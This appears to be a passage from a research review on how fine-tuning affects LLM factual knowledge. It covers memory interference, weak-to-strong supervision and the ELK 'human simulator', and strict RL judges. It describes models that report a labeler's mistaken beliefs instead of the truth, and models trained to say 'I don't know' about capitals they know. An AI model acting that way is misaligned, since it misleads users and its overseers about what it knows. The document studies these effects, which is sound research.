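| Before training | 82.0% | 38.8% |
| Standard SFT | 79.5% | 50.5% |
| Self-distillation | 85.2% | 52.3% |
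| Attention only | 86.0% | 47.2% |

Accuracy under standard SFT rose to 86.9%, then fell 7.4 points, ending only 2.6 points below where it began. Both remedies avoided most of that fall. However, these differences come from just 229 questions and one small model. Training on Alpaca did less damage than training on thousands of bare facts.

### Bergadena and Milan

Overwriting could happen because the model runs out of room, or because new facts interfere with similar old ones. Kaplan and colleagues distinguished between these explanations and the habit explanation by inventing places and assigning each to a real country. Some names recombined pieces of real ones, such as "Bergadena" from Bergamo and Pasadena, while others were random identifiers such as "Loc_fcfb46ee". The questions, countries and training were the same for both kinds of name.

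The model learned all the invented facts in both cases. With a million name-like places, its accuracy on real places it had known fell by 39 points from its peak. With random identifiers, it fell by only 0 to 4 points at every size from a thousand facts to a million. If the cause were a shortage of storage space, accuracy should have fallen by similar amounts in both cases, since the model had just as many facts to store. Replacing the countries in the answers with invented names or codes made little difference, as accuracy still fell by 38 to 41 points for name-like places and 4 for random identifiers.

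Random identifiers differ from city names in many ways, so Kaplan and colleagues also made two intermediate kinds of name by replacing one or two tokens of each invented name with pieces of identifiers. Before fine-tuning, they measured how similar the model's internal representation of each kind was to its representations of real cities. They then trained the model on 10,000 facts about each kind of name.

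| Invented names | Similarity to real cities | Accuracy lost on known places |
|---|---|---|
| Random identifiers | 0.45 | 2.1 points |
| Two tokens replaced | 0.58 | 3.8 points |
| One token replaced | 0.64 | 7.2 points |
| Recombined place names | 0.71 | 10.3 points |

The loss rises steadily with similarity, which is hard to explain if the only factor is how often training makes the model answer unfamiliar questions. The model's representations of real places also shifted about twice as far after training on name-like places as after training on random identifiers. With self-distillation, training on name-like places shifted them no further than random identifiers did.

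### How one fact disturbs another

To explain why resemblance matters, Kaplan and colleagues treat the model's factual memory as one large matrix:

W = Σₓ u_f(x) kₓᵀ

Here kₓ is the model's internal representation of place *x*, called its key, and u_f(x) is the direction in the model's output that represents the country of *x*. To look up a place, the model multiplies W by the place's key and compares the result with each country's direction. This gives every country *y* a score, s_y(x) = u_yᵀ W kₓ, and the model picks the country with the highest score.

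A training step on a new fact changes the scores of an old place by

change in s_y(old) = η × ⟨u_y, u_new − ū⟩ × ⟨k_new, k_old⟩

η is the learning rate, u_new is the direction of the new answer, and ū is the average direction of the answers that the model currently predicts. The first inner product measures how strongly the step favors country *y*. The second is the overlap between the two places' keys, and it determines how much of the change reaches the old place.

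Suppose Milan scores 5 for Italy and 3 for Greece, and each step teaching the model that Bergadena is in Greece adds 1 to Bergadena's score for Greece. If the two keys overlap by 0.7, each step also adds 0.7 to Milan's score for Greece. After three steps that score is 5.1, and the model puts Milan in Greece if Milan's score for Italy is still 5. If the overlap were 0.05, as it might be for a random identifier, three steps would add only 0.15 to Milan's score for Greece.

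With thousands of new places, some push Milan toward Greece and others toward Peru or Japan, so the effects partly cancel. What remains is a random disturbance. Kaplan and colleagues estimate the chance of forgetting a fact as

Pr(forget) ≈ g(m / (η√(S/d)))

where *g* is a decreasing function, *m* is the lead of the right answer over its nearest competitor, *d* is the number of dimensions in a key, and *S* is the number of new facts multiplied by their average squared overlap with the old one. Facts with a small lead should be the easiest to lose. That fits another of their results, in which accuracy on MaybeKnown facts fell from about 64% to 43%, a larger drop than for HighlyKnown ones.

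The formula doesn't fit every comparison. If the measured similarities stand in for overlap, a million random identifiers with an average similarity of 0.45 give an *S* of at least 0.45² × 1,000,000, or about 200,000. For 10,000 name-like places, *S* can't exceed 10,000. The identifiers should therefore have caused more forgetting, but they caused a loss of 4 points, compared with about 10 for the name-like places. Perhaps much of the 0.45 is harmless similarity that all of the model's representations share. The derivation also assumes that the keys stay fixed, although they moved in the experiments. So the equation explains well why training on Bergadena can make the model forget facts about Milan, but it can't yet predict how much forgetting a given training set will cause.

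### Erased facts or facts out of reach

Zucchet, Bornschein and colleagues (2025), in *How do language models learn facts?*, reached a similar conclusion with models they trained from scratch on biographies of 64,000 invented people. When they fine-tuned such a model on new people, its performance on the original ones collapsed within a few hundred steps, before it had learned much about the new ones. Mixing in biographies of the original people helped it recover but didn't prevent the early collapse. Further training on people the model had rarely seen didn't cause this collapse, and raised accuracy on them from about 50% to nearly 70%.

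The attention patterns barely changed during fine-tuning, so the damage was probably in the feed-forward layers. Zucchet and colleagues supported this by reproducing the main results in a tiny network without attention. It stored 8,192 pairs of random keys and answers in 256 hidden units, and lost old pairs when it learned new ones. Its keys had no special resemblance to one another, so resemblance can't fully explain the forgetting in a network that crowded. Kaplan and colleagues may have seen so little forgetting with random identifiers partly because their 1.5-billion-parameter model had more room.

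Zucchet and colleagues also found evidence of guessing before any fine-tuning. As soon as their models began to learn facts about individuals, they also gave confident wrong answers about people who weren't in the training data. This supports the rival view that pretraining alone produces guessing. But the models were less confident about these people than about those they had seen, and later training that rewarded abstaining could use this difference. Zucchet and colleagues suggest that the overconfidence also contributes to the early collapse, because the model needs many training steps to correct it and damages stored facts in the meantime.

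Dang and colleagues found that after training on Unknown facts, Qwen2.5-1.5B paid less attention to the person's name in a question. Accuracy tended to drop more where attention had fallen further. Forcing the attention layers' outputs to stay close to their original values reduced the accuracy drop, so the change in attention seems to be partly responsible. This agrees with Ghosal and colleagues' work on obscure facts, but not with the stable attention that Zucchet and colleagues saw. The results may differ because Zucchet and colleagues fine-tuned on biographies in the same format as the pretraining data, while Dang and colleagues' model also had to learn to answer questions.

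Dang and colleagues then tried a remedy called KnownPatch, which adds a small batch of Known examples at the very end of training. They first tested it on the worst case, where all the earlier examples were Unknown. When the final batch made up 20% of the data, accuracy on the invented people nearly matched that of a model trained only on Known facts. Shuffling the same examples together worked less well. Pletenev and colleagues found that mixing helped somewhat when they taught their model ten new facts. Adding ten well-known facts for each new one reduced the share of questions that dropped to a lower knowledge category from 24.5% to 15.8%, but adding one paraphrase of each new question worked just as well.

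The final batch in the KnownPatch experiment helped even with kinds of fact it left out. Examples about universities, for instance, can't restore a birth year that training has erased, so many of the "lost" facts must still have been in the model, which had stopped retrieving them. Kaplan and colleagues also say that interference may damage recall without erasing what is stored.

Dang and colleagues also measured how the loss of accuracy spreads between tasks that involve some reasoning about a person. Training on Unknown facts in one task lowered accuracy on that task by 25.6 points. Accuracy fell by 16.6 points on questions with similar wording but a different meaning, such as whether a birth year is even instead of odd, and by only 6.7 points on questions with the same meaning but very different wording. Similar wording therefore mattered in their experiments much as similar names did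 in Kaplan and colleagues' experiments.

A model that attends less to the name and more to the rest of the question is also close to guessing blindly. It answers "What major did this person study?" with a plausible major, whoever the person is. If it does this for people whose facts it has stored, guessing can lower its accuracy on those facts without overwriting any of them. This makes guessing and forgetting harder to tell apart than the contrast between them suggests.

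### Why both results can be right

Kaplan and colleagues argue that the habit explanation predicts similar damage whatever the new places are called. Their results with random identifiers are strong evidence against habit as an explanation of forgetting. But they tested the model only on questions it had answered correctly before training. Kang and colleagues' claim concerns questions the model can't answer, and it doesn't imply that a model should get worse at locating Milan. A model could learn the locations of a million places named with random identifiers, still place Milan in Italy, and become more likely to invent a country for a town it has never come across. Kaplan and colleagues' test would not detect that change.

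The attention-only model was trained repeatedly on 8,000 unfamiliar questions and memorized almost none of the answers. Kang and colleagues expect a model to settle on a blind guess under those conditions. Freezing the feed-forward layers could therefore protect stored facts but leave the model just as likely to guess, or more likely. Self-distillation may have the same problem. The frozen teacher had learned only from examples with answers, so staying close to it doesn't teach the model to abstain. The Alpaca test covered only facts the model already had.

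Kang and colleagues' experiments don't rule out the loss of stored facts. Their models still did well on familiar questions, but the experiments didn't include a copy trained without unfamiliar examples, which might have done better. Some of the wrong answers to unfamiliar questions could also reflect forgetting, because a question counted as unfamiliar even if the pretrained model got it right four times out of 12.

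Some evidence suggests that fine-tuning can change how often a model abstains without destroying its internal distinction between questions it can and cannot answer. In *Fine-Tuned LLMs Know They Don't Know*, Shi, Wang and colleagues (2025) fine-tuned Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct on HotpotQA, a question-answering dataset. The model became much less likely to decline questions that have no valid answer. However, a simple classifier trained on the original model's internal states could still tell answerable from unanswerable questions when applied to the fine-tuned model. About 60 training steps on data that included "I don't know" restored much of the abstaining.

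Shi and colleagues also reset about a fifth of the weights to their original values, with a small correction to fit the rest. On average over five tests, this widened the gap between refusal rates on unanswerable and answerable questions from 31 to 43 points, while accuracy on HotpotQA stayed within half a point. A change in behavior explains this better than a loss of knowledge. But many of the test questions rested on false premises or asked about things that don't exist, which may be easier to detect than a gap in the model's memory. They also didn't compare known with unknown training facts, so ordinary practice at answering could have caused the change.

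### An experiment that could separate them

A better test would combine the invented places with the option to abstain. The researchers would first train a model to say "I don't know" about real places it can't locate, and check that it does so on new questions. They would then fine-tune three copies of the model on equal numbers of answers. The first would be trained on the countries of invented places with name-like labels, the second on the countries of places labeled with random identifiers, and the third only on facts the model already knew. The third copy is essential because practice at giving answers may reduce abstention even when the model already knows every answer.

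The most informative comparison is between the second and third copies. Random identifiers do little damage to stored facts, so a difference in abstention between these copies would be hard to attribute to overwriting.

| Test of the copy trained on random identifiers | If unfamiliar facts only overwrite | If they also teach a general habit |
|---|---|---|
| Accuracy on places the model knew | Almost unchanged | Almost unchanged |
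| "I don't know" about real places it can't locate | As often as the copy trained on known facts | Less often |
| "I don't know" about new random identifiers | As often as the copy trained on known facts | Less often |

The copy trained on name-like places couldn't settle the question by itself. "I don't know" is an answer the model has learned to give for unfamiliar towns, so the memory equation applies to it as well. Teaching the model that Bergadena is in Greece could displace "I don't know" as the top answer for a similar-sounding town, just as it displaces Italy for Milan. The model would then abstain less often because of interference, without having learned a general habit of guessing.

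The result could also be mixed. A model can presumably tell that "Loc_fcfb46ee" is a code, and it might learn to answer questions about codes while still abstaining on unfamiliar towns. It would then have learned to guess, but only on questions that resemble the training examples. Repeating the test with the half-altered names would show how far the guessing spreads.

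## Whether a stronger model copies a weaker labeler's factual mistakes

Most of the fine-tuning experiments described so far gave a model correct answers that it hadn't learned. In the opposite case, the labeler writes wrong answers to questions that the model could have answered correctly. Suppose a labeler assumes that a country's best-known city is its capital, and writes Sydney for Australia, Toronto for Canada and Istanbul for Turkey, while the model has stored Canberra, Ottawa and Ankara. After fine-tuning on these answers, the model might make the same mistake about other countries, or it might treat the wrong labels as noise and keep giving the right capitals.

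### Predicting the labeler or reporting the facts

Christiano, Cotra and Xu (2021) named these two outcomes in *Eliciting latent knowledge*. They imagine an AI system that guards a diamond and can predict what the security cameras will show. People train it to answer questions such as whether the diamond is still there, using their own answers as labels. A "direct translator" puts what the system has worked out into human terms. A "human simulator" gives the answer that a person watching the same video would give. The two give identical answers when people can see what is going on, but differ when a thief has tampered with the camera in a way people can't detect.

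If the labelers ever make a mistake, training favors the simulator, because it reproduces the mistake. Suppose the labelers mark statements as true or false and get 10% wrong, and the model knows the truth about all of them. If it can't predict which labels are wrong, the best it can do is to give the true verdict a probability of 0.9, for an average loss of

−(0.9 × ln 0.9 + 0.1 × ln 0.1) ≈ 0.33

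A model that predicts every mistake can bring the loss down to zero, at the cost of being wrong about 10% of the statements.

A stronger model might not copy a weaker labeler's factual mistakes, because it would first have to learn to predict them. Fine-tuning is short, and a pretrained model may already represent whether a statement is true, but it has no existing representation of one labeler's errors. The truth would then be the easier pattern to learn, and the labels would only need to show the model which of its abilities to use.

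### Strong students with weak labelers

Burns, Izmailov and colleagues (2023) ran the first large test of this idea at OpenAI in *Weak-to-Strong Generalization*. They fine-tuned a small model, the labeler, on correct answers to half of a dataset and had it label the other half. They then fine-tuned a larger model, the student, on those labels. For comparison, they fine-tuned another copy of the larger model on correct labels, which gives a ceiling for the student's performance. All the models came from the GPT-4 family, and the largest used about ten million times as much pretraining computation as the smallest.

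Their measure, performance gap recovered (PGR), is the share of the distance from labeler to ceiling that the student covers:

PGR = (student − labeler) / (ceiling − labeler)

Performance gap recovered (PGR) is 0 for a student no better than its labeler and 1 for a student that does as well as the same model trained on correct labels. *Selective Weak-to-Strong Generalization* (Lang, Huang and Li, 2025) reports results on SciQ, a set of science questions such as "What are the little sacs at the end of the bronchioles called?" The model sees a proposed answer and judges whether it is correct. GPT-2, the labeler, was right 64.7% of the time. Qwen-14B scored 77.9% after training on GPT-2's labels and 93.4% after training on correct ones, so the PGR is (77.9 − 64.7) / (93.4 − 64.7), or 46%. With the same two models, PGR was only 4% on BoolQ and 21% on CosmosQA, two datasets where the answer depends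 on a passage supplied with the question.

Burns and colleagues tested 22 language tasks and two other kinds of problem.

| Task | What the student produces | Gap recovered by ordinary fine-tuning |
|---|---|---|
| Language tasks | Yes or no | Above 20% even with very weak labelers, and often above 50% for the largest students |
| Chess puzzles | A move | Near zero with the smallest labelers, and up to 40% or more when labeler and student were closer in size |
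| Reward modeling | Which of two chatbot responses people prefer | About 10%, and almost never above 20% |

Students beat their labelers in nearly every setting, so they didn't simply copy the labelers' mistakes, but most still fell well short of the ceiling. The weak result for reward modeling also matters for RL, which often uses reward models to score outputs. Burns and colleagues couldn't fully explain that result, but they improved PGR by 10 to 20 points by first training the student to predict the text of the responses, without showing it which ones people preferred. This fits the idea that a student benefits when it already represents what the labels are about.

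### How much the students copied

Burns and colleagues also measured agreement, the share of test questions on which the student gives the same answer as the labeler. Suppose a labeler is right on 65 of 100 yes-or-no questions and the student agrees with it on 80. They can agree on at most 65 right answers, so they must share at least 15 mistakes. Agreement was consistently high, and often noticeably higher than the labeler's accuracy.

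Some of these shared mistakes probably had nothing to do with the labels, since a question that is hard for a small model may be hard for a large one too. The training curves are better evidence of copying. When the student was much larger than the labeler, its accuracy often rose at first, then fell before it had seen every training example once. On the language tasks, stopping each student at its peak accuracy would have raised PGR by about 15 points over the end of training, but finding that peak requires correct answers to check against. *From Linear to Nonlinear* (Oh, Song and Yun, 2025) found a similar rise and fall in a mathematical analysis of small networks with plentiful data. In that analysis, the student corrects wrong labels early in training, but too much further training can undo the benefit. In Gekhman and colleagues' experiment, the harm from Unknown facts also came late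 in training.

Larger students copied fewer of the labeler's mistakes than smaller ones, although they had more capacity to learn them. Burns and colleagues suggest that a pretrained model has difficulty fitting a smaller model's errors, at least when fine-tuning data is limited.

They then changed the training loss so that the student could disagree with its labels. The new target mixes the labeler's probability with the student's own verdict, rounded to 0 or 1:

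target = (1 − α) × labeler's probability + α × student's rounded verdict

For example, suppose the labeler gives a correct answer a probability of 0.3 and the student gives it 0.8, which rounds to 1. The confidence loss gives the student's rounded prediction a weight of α. At α = 0.75, the highest value used, the target is 0.25 × 0.3 + 0.75 × 1 = 0.825, so training raises the student's probability slightly. Ordinary fine-tuning would pull it down toward 0.3. With the smallest labeler and the largest student, the confidence loss raised median performance gap recovered (PGR) on the language tasks from about 25% to nearly 80%, mainly because the student copied fewer of the labeler's mistakes.

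The confidence loss helps only if the student's own judgments are good. When Lang and colleagues applied it to BoolQ with GPT-2's labels, Qwen-14B's accuracy dropped from 65.9% to 62.2%, below GPT-2's own 64.9%. They had more success with a classifier that estimates whether the student knows the answer to a question. If the student probably knows the answer, it learns from its own label. Otherwise, it learns from a smoothed version of the labeler's. The share of the performance gap recovered (PGR) rose from 46% to 65% on SciQ and from 4% to 15% on BoolQ. However, they needed other datasets with correct answers to train the classifier.

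### Slips and misconceptions

Two equally accurate labelers can have very different effects on the models trained on their labels. Burns and colleagues showed this by training simple classifiers on a model's internal representations of SciQ questions. The labeler could use only some of the features in these representations, while the student could use all of those and more. The student could therefore reproduce all of the labeler's mistakes, and it ended up hardly more accurate than the labeler.

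They then replaced those mistakes with random ones, flipping correct labels until accuracy was the same as before. The student became much more accurate than its labels, because the errors had no pattern for it to learn. In a third version, they added random errors to the labels of a classifier that the student could imitate. The student got back to roughly that classifier's accuracy, because it filtered out the random errors but kept the systematic ones.

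Burns and colleagues kept the error rate fixed and changed which labels were wrong, and the students' performance varied widely. Students learned the errors quickly when the wrong labels were all on the longest questions, but often kept improving throughout training when the wrong labels were random. The experiment used simple classifiers, but full fine-tuning gave similar results.

In the most extreme test, every question came with a sentence giving the labeler's verdict, such as "I think this is correct. What do you think?" The student could then match the labeler's labels by repeating the verdict. Average PGR fell from about 20% to 0.2%, and even with the confidence loss, it fell from about 80% to 5%.

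Li and Cai (2026), in *Accuracy Is Not Value*, describe the same effect mathematically for students that learn a linear function. They split the labeler's error into a part that the student can represent and a part that it can't. The student inherits all of the first part and filters out the second, so

student's error = error with perfect labels + part of the labeler's error that the student can represent

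with each term measured as a mean squared error. In one of their examples, the labelers have an average squared error of 5 in both of two cases, but the student's error is 3 in one case and 6 in the other. The difference is whether most of the labelers' error lies outside what the student can represent. They also prove that unlabeled data can't generally show which case applies, though a limited number of correct labels can.

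A labeler who confuses capitals with famous cities, and so writes "Sydney" as the capital of Australia, does more harm than one who makes the same number of careless slips. A model can predict the first labeler's errors even for countries it has never seen labeled. A careless slip, such as copying "Wellington" from the wrong row of a table, doesn't help it predict the label for the next country.

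A model trained on human text may be especially good at predicting that a person will mistake Sydney for Australia's capital, because people have often made that mistake in writing and others have corrected them. Burns and colleagues warn that their results may be too optimistic for this reason, since their strong models had learned a great deal about how people write and think but had not been trained to predict a small model's mistakes.

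### Labelers that know different things

Goel, Strüber and colleagues (2025), in *Great Models Think Alike and this Undermines AI Oversight*, asked whether students gain more from labelers whose mistakes differ from their own. Their measure of similarity starts from how often two models agree and adjusts for the agreement expected by chance:

similarity = (observed agreement − chance agreement) / (1 − chance agreement)

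If two models each get 90% of yes-or-no questions right, and their mistakes are unrelated, they agree on 0.9 × 0.9 + 0.1 × 0.1 = 82% of questions. If they actually agree on 91%, their similarity is (0.91 − 0.82) / (1 − 0.82) = 0.5. The full measure also accounts for the probabilities the models give each option.

Goel and colleagues paired four labelers of 1 to 3 billion parameters with three students of 7 to 9 billion, and trained all 12 pairs on 15 of the language tasks with a version of the confidence loss. The less similar the labeler and the student, the more the student improved (r = −0.85). Much of that correlation reflects differences in accuracy between labeler and student. After controlling for those differences, it was −0.35, which is still statistically significant. A correlation can't show that dissimilarity caused the improvement.

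On average, the students were right 75.1% of the time before training and 82.5% after training on the labelers' answers. The labelers were right 79.2% of the time, and started out ahead of the students because they had already been fine-tuned on the task. Students trained on correct labels reached 86.3%, so training on the labelers' answers closed about 46% of the average gap between the labelers and those students.

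On yes-or-no questions that the labeler got wrong but a copy of the student trained on correct labels got right, the student was right 71.9% of the time and gave the labeler's wrong answer the other 28%. On questions that the labeler got right but the copy got wrong, the student was right 42.2% of the time. Goel and colleagues conclude that the student also learned things from the labeler that it hadn't known. Some of those right answers may be luck, though, since retraining a model can change its answers to borderline questions.

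They also compared 130 existing models and found that more capable models make more similar mistakes. If a developer uses one capable model to label data for another, the labels may therefore confirm factual mistakes that both models already make. The trained model would keep making those mistakes, but a knowledge gap wouldn't be the cause.

### How easily a model finds the truth

The more hopeful prediction assumes that truth is a prominent pattern in what the model has learned. *Unsupervised Elicitation of Language Models* (Wen, Ankner and colleagues, 2025) tested this on TruthfulQA, a set of questions about common misconceptions, without using anyone's labels. The method searches for a set of true-or-false labels that lets the model predict each label from the others and that follows simple rules, such as that two different answers can't both be true. The resulting labels worked about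 as well as correct ones with Llama 3 70B, and somewhat less well with the 8-billion-parameter version.

A large model can therefore tell many popular misconceptions from the truth. But the method depends on the model already having the right concept. It did no better than chance when Wen and colleagues defined the better of two poems as the one that mentioned the sun.

Another experiment used labels from real people, on a task where the model was far better than its labelers. Given two blog posts, one by a man and one by a woman, five annotators picked out the man's post only 60% of the time. The model reached 80% with its own labels, the same as with correct ones, but scored lower when its prompt contained examples labeled by the annotators.

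However, truth isn't always the most prominent pattern. *Three Concrete Challenges and Two Hopes for the Safety of Unsupervised Elicitation* (Canavan, Shrivastava and colleagues, 2026) used Llama 3.1 8B to classify political statements either by accuracy or by political leaning. Most of the methods tested picked up the political leaning even when the prompt asked about accuracy. The methods also did worse at identifying correct solutions to math problems when the prompt mentioned that a character agreed with one of the solutions. These methods learned either without labels or from labels on an easier task, so the results don't directly measure copying, but they suggest that a model may represent what somebody believes more prominently than what is true, which would make a human simulator easy to learn.

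A model that has learned to repeat mistakes may still hold the right answers. Mallen, Brumley and colleagues (2023), in *Eliciting Latent Knowledge from "Quirky" Language Models*, fine-tuned models to make systematic errors only when the name "Bob" appeared in the prompt. They then trained probes to read the correct answer from the models' internal states. True and false answers were harder to tell apart when the prompt mentioned Bob, and the best method recovered 89% of that gap, or 75% on questions harder than those used to train the probe. But these models still had to answer correctly when Bob wasn't mentioned, and they needed the facts to do so. A model whose labeler is always wrong about a subject might not retain the facts as well.

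### From yes-or-no labels to written answers

In nearly all of these experiments, the model classifies an answer that someone else has written. A chatbot has to write the answer itself, often by sampling, which makes even a labeler's careless mistakes more harmful.

Suppose labelers write the right capital for 70% of countries, and the stronger model knows every capital. If the labelers' errors are slips scattered over many cities, the model imitates them best by giving each right answer a probability of 0.7 and each wrong answer very little. If the errors follow from one misconception, the model can predict them, so it imitates the labelers best by giving their wrong answers nearly all the probability for the affected countries.

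| Labelers' errors | Right when the student gives its most likely answer | Right when it samples an answer |
|---|---|---|
| Scattered slips | 100% | 70% |
| One predictable misconception | 70% | 70% |

Classification studies usually report the kind of accuracy shown in the middle column. By that measure, the student in the slips row seems to make none of its labelers' mistakes, yet its sampled answers are wrong as often as theirs. Sampling at a low temperature, which favors likely answers, would bring the student's sampled accuracy closer to 100% in that row, but it wouldn't help with the misconception.

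Yao, Yang and colleagues (2025), in *Understanding the Capabilities and Limitations of Weak-to-Strong Generalization*, show that a student can inherit its labeler's calibration as well. For yes-or-no tasks, their result implies that

|student's calibration error − labeler's calibration error| ≤ √(1 − e^(−d))

where calibration error is the average gap between confidence and accuracy, and *d* measures how far the student's probabilities differ from the labeler's. If *d* is 0.01, the right side is about 0.10, so a labeler with a calibration error of 0.20 produces a student with an error between 0.10 and 0.30. The closer the imitation, the narrower the range. In their experiments with GPT-2 and Pythia models, larger students also tended to be worse calibrated. The task was to predict which responses people found less harmful, so the size of the effect on factual questions could be quite different.

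Of the tasks Burns and colleagues tested, chess is the most like writing an answer, because the student had to name a move and the labels were the labeler's single best moves. The chess results were less encouraging than those on the language tasks. PGR fell as students grew larger, and some students with very weak labelers did worse than the same model without fine-tuning. The chess students also trained for five epochs without early stopping, compared with at most two for the language tasks, which may have given them more time to learn the labeler's mistakes.

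The confidence loss is also hard to apply to written answers. Burns and colleagues set its rounding threshold so that half of the examples in each batch count as "yes". This makes sense for balanced yes-or-no questions but has no obvious equivalent when any city name could be the answer. Davidson and colleagues found that models can recognize some moderately obscure facts that they can't reliably produce, so a student that correctly rejects "Sydney" in a classification test won't necessarily write "Canberra".

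A labeler who knows less may also write "I don't know", which a model could copy more easily than a false belief. The questions people can't answer are mostly about obscure subjects, and a language model can probably tell from its training text which subjects are obscure. It could then learn to abstain on all little-known places, even those whose capitals it knows. Wrong labels on the longest questions were similarly easy to learn because they depended on a simple feature, the question's length. The students in these experiments couldn't abstain, so their results don't show how much knowledge a model would withhold.

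## What a judge that rejects correct answers teaches

If a judge rejects enough correct answers, abstaining earns more reward than answering, as calculated earlier. False rejections also tend to follow patterns, so the model may learn to abstain on a whole type of question.

### Why judges reject right answers

Sometimes the judge doesn't know the answer. *No Free Labels* (Krumdick, Lovering and colleagues, 2025) collected people's verdicts on 1,200 language model responses, including some to finance questions. OwnYourAI's *Enterprise AI Analysis*, a summary of the work, reports that model judges graded poorly when they couldn't answer the question themselves. The judges agreed with people much more often when they had a good human-written answer to compare with.

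A checker that has the right answer may still fail to recognize it in another form. *TinyV* (Xu, Li and colleagues, 2025) examined a widely used program that compares answers to math problems with an answer key. The program had marked about 226,000 of one model's responses as wrong. Two language models graded these again and agreed that 38.5% were right, and a manual check of 200 of the responses they approved found one mistake. The most common cause of the wrongful rejections was ordinary words in the answer or the key, followed by differences in formatting and notation, such as an interval written as an inequality.

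Human judges seem more likely to accept wrong answers than to reject correct ones. In *Human Feedback Is Not Gold Standard*, Hosking, Blunsom and Bartolo (2023) had language models write summaries, product descriptions and how-to guides in different tones. Crowdworkers who were told to check facts on Wikipedia or Google marked factual errors, and the researchers then checked a sample themselves. The figures leave out responses that declined the request.

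| Tone of the response | Crowdworkers found a factual error | Researchers found a factual error |
|---|---|---|
| Cautious | 7.1% | 12.5% |
| Normal | 4.3% | 20.3% |
| Assertive | 2.2% | 24.6% |

The researchers checked only about 60 responses in each tone, so the error rates are rough estimates. Still, the crowdworkers found the fewest errors in the assertive responses, which contained the most. In a related test, declining a reasonable request lowered the overall scores crowdworkers gave more than any other fault, and factual errors lowered them much less. Training on such scores would favor confident guessing over abstaining.

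Model judges often give too much credit to wrong solutions, whereas rule-based checkers reject right ones, according to *Reinforcement Learning with Verifiable yet Noisy Rewards under Imperfect Verifiers* (2025). A developer who wants a model judge to teach abstention therefore has to make it stricter, and the stricter judge starts to reject many right answers.

### Making a lenient judge stricter

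Yue and Vance studied this in 814 RL runs. They trained Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct and Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct to answer short closed-book questions or say "I don't know". The rewards were those in the earlier calculation, with 0.5 for abstaining. In each run, they used 750 questions from one of three datasets for training and about 750 others for testing. The main judges were models of 8 to 13 billion parameters that estimated the probability that each answer was correct without seeing a reference answer.

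Such a judge normally accepts any answer it scores above 0.5. At that threshold, Qwen3.5-9B was too lenient to teach abstention. On PopQA, a dataset of questions about single facts, it accepted 49% of Llama's wrong answers, so wrong answers earned about as much reward on average as abstaining. Telling the judge to accept only answers it was certain of made little difference, so Yue and Vance raised the threshold.

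The table shows this judge's results on the untrained Llama's PopQA answers. The last column, explained below, covers capitals that Llama knew before training.

| Judge's setting | Score needed | Right answers rejected | Wrong answers accepted | Former-state capitals withheld after training |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Default | 0.50 | 13% | 49% | 0% |
| Accepts as many answers as the answer key | 0.80 | 26% | 18% | 42% |
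| Accepts about 50% | 0.94 | 42% | 6% | 88% |
| Accepts about 35% | 0.98 | 56% | 2% | 98% |

At the strictest threshold, 0.98, the judge rejected "Rome" as the capital of the Roman Republic because it gave that answer a 0.96 probability of being correct.

Any judge this strict would have rejected many right answers. About 83% of the untrained Llama's answers were right, and the judge accepted 37% of all answers. Even if it had accepted no wrong ones, it would have had to reject

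1 − 0.37/0.83 ≈ 55%

of the right ones. It actually rejected 56%, so at this setting a better-informed judge could hardly have rejected fewer. It could only have rejected different ones.

The judge's lack of knowledge explains some of its false rejections. Yue and Vance asked the judge, Qwen3.5-9B, to answer TriviaQA questions itself. It answered 93% correctly where it had accepted Llama's correct answer, but only 67% where it had rejected Llama's correct answer. For Qwen2.5's answers, the figures were 96% and 81%. The judge was thus more likely to reject correct answers to questions it couldn't answer, but most of its false rejections concerned facts it could produce, so the gap was often in confidence rather than knowledge.

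### Capitals of former states

The judges were especially likely to reject correct answers about the capitals of states that no longer exist. At its strictest setting, Qwen3.5-9B accepted 13% of the untrained models' correct answers about former states, compared with about 85% for present-day countries.

To see whether this doubt affected new questions, Yue and Vance wrote 270 questions about the capitals of former states and 65 about present-day ones, and used none of them in training. Before training, Llama could correctly answer 187 of the former-state questions and all 65 of the others. After training with the strictest version of this judge, it withheld its answers to 98% of the 187 and about 1% of the 65. It still gave the correct capital for Kazakhstan, but it answered "I don't know" for the Roman Empire, Yugoslavia and South Vietnam, although all 32 answers sampled for each before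 training had been right.

Very few training examples caused this. Only 17 of the 750 training questions asked for the capital of a former state. Llama answered 12 of them correctly, and the judge rejected 11 of those answers.

Yue and Vance then blocked the words "I don't know" as the trained model wrote its answers. The model gave the right capital for 94% of the questions it had declined to answer, so it had mostly kept the facts but stopped stating them. This differs from the overwriting that Kaplan and colleagues saw, where the model gave wrong answers about places it had previously learned about.

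Strictness alone explains part of the loss. For comparison, Yue and Vance trained models with an answer key that rejected right answers at random, often enough to make the models abstain about as much as the judge-trained models did. Llama then withheld 50% of the former-state capitals it had known, and Qwen2.5 withheld 19%, presumably because they had already been less sure of these capitals. With four judges at the strictest setting, Llama withheld 89–98% and Qwen2.5 withheld 53–82%.

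The contrast is clearer when the judge accepts as many answers as the answer key. With random rejections at that acceptance rate, Llama lost only 4–5% of the former-state capitals, compared with 42% under the Qwen3.5-9B judge and 38% under the Mistral judge. But the loss under Qwen3.5-9B ranged from 10% to 68% in individual runs, and the losses under the other two judges were only 3% and 7%. A moderately strict judge can therefore make a model lose much of a category, but doesn't always.

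### Changing twelve verdicts by hand

To test whether the twelve right training answers about former states caused the loss, Yue and Vance built a grader that copied the strict Mistral judge's rejections of right answers on the training questions. They then set its verdicts on those twelve answers by hand and changed nothing else. They repeated the test for Llama with a more lenient grader, which copied Qwen3.5-9B's rejections at the setting that matches the answer key.

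The table shows the share of known former-state capitals that each model withheld on new questions.

| Right answers rejected, out of twelve | Qwen2.5, strict grader | Llama, strict grader | Llama, lenient grader |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 15% | 31% | 5% |
| 4 | 41% | 85% | – |
| 8 | 81% | 91% | – |
| 12 | 76% | 97% | 90% |

The last column is the best evidence that the twelve verdicts were the cause. Llama abstained on only 6–8% of ordinary new questions with either version of the lenient grader, so a general tendency to abstain can't explain the difference. All three runs in which the grader rejected the twelve answers also lost far more capitals than any of the three in which it accepted them.

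Llama answered 12 of the category's 17 training questions correctly, but the judge rejected four of those answers. Attempting all 17 therefore earned about 8/17, or 0.47, on average, slightly less than the 0.5 for abstaining. If Llama treats these questions as a group, the reward favors abstaining on all of them, which could explain why it stopped answering most of the category. The calculation is only a rough guide, because Yue and Vance found that a simple expected-reward rule didn't explain the differences between judges.

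If Llama treated questions as a group, that would also explain why its behavior was more extreme than the judge's. At its strictest setting, the OLMo judge rejected 84% of Llama's correct answers about former states and 46% of those about present-day countries. After training with this judge, Llama withheld 89% of the former-state capitals and only 5% of the present-day ones. It also withheld most of the former-state answers that the judge would have accepted. Llama seems to have learned a rule about the type of question, even though the judge scored each answer individually.

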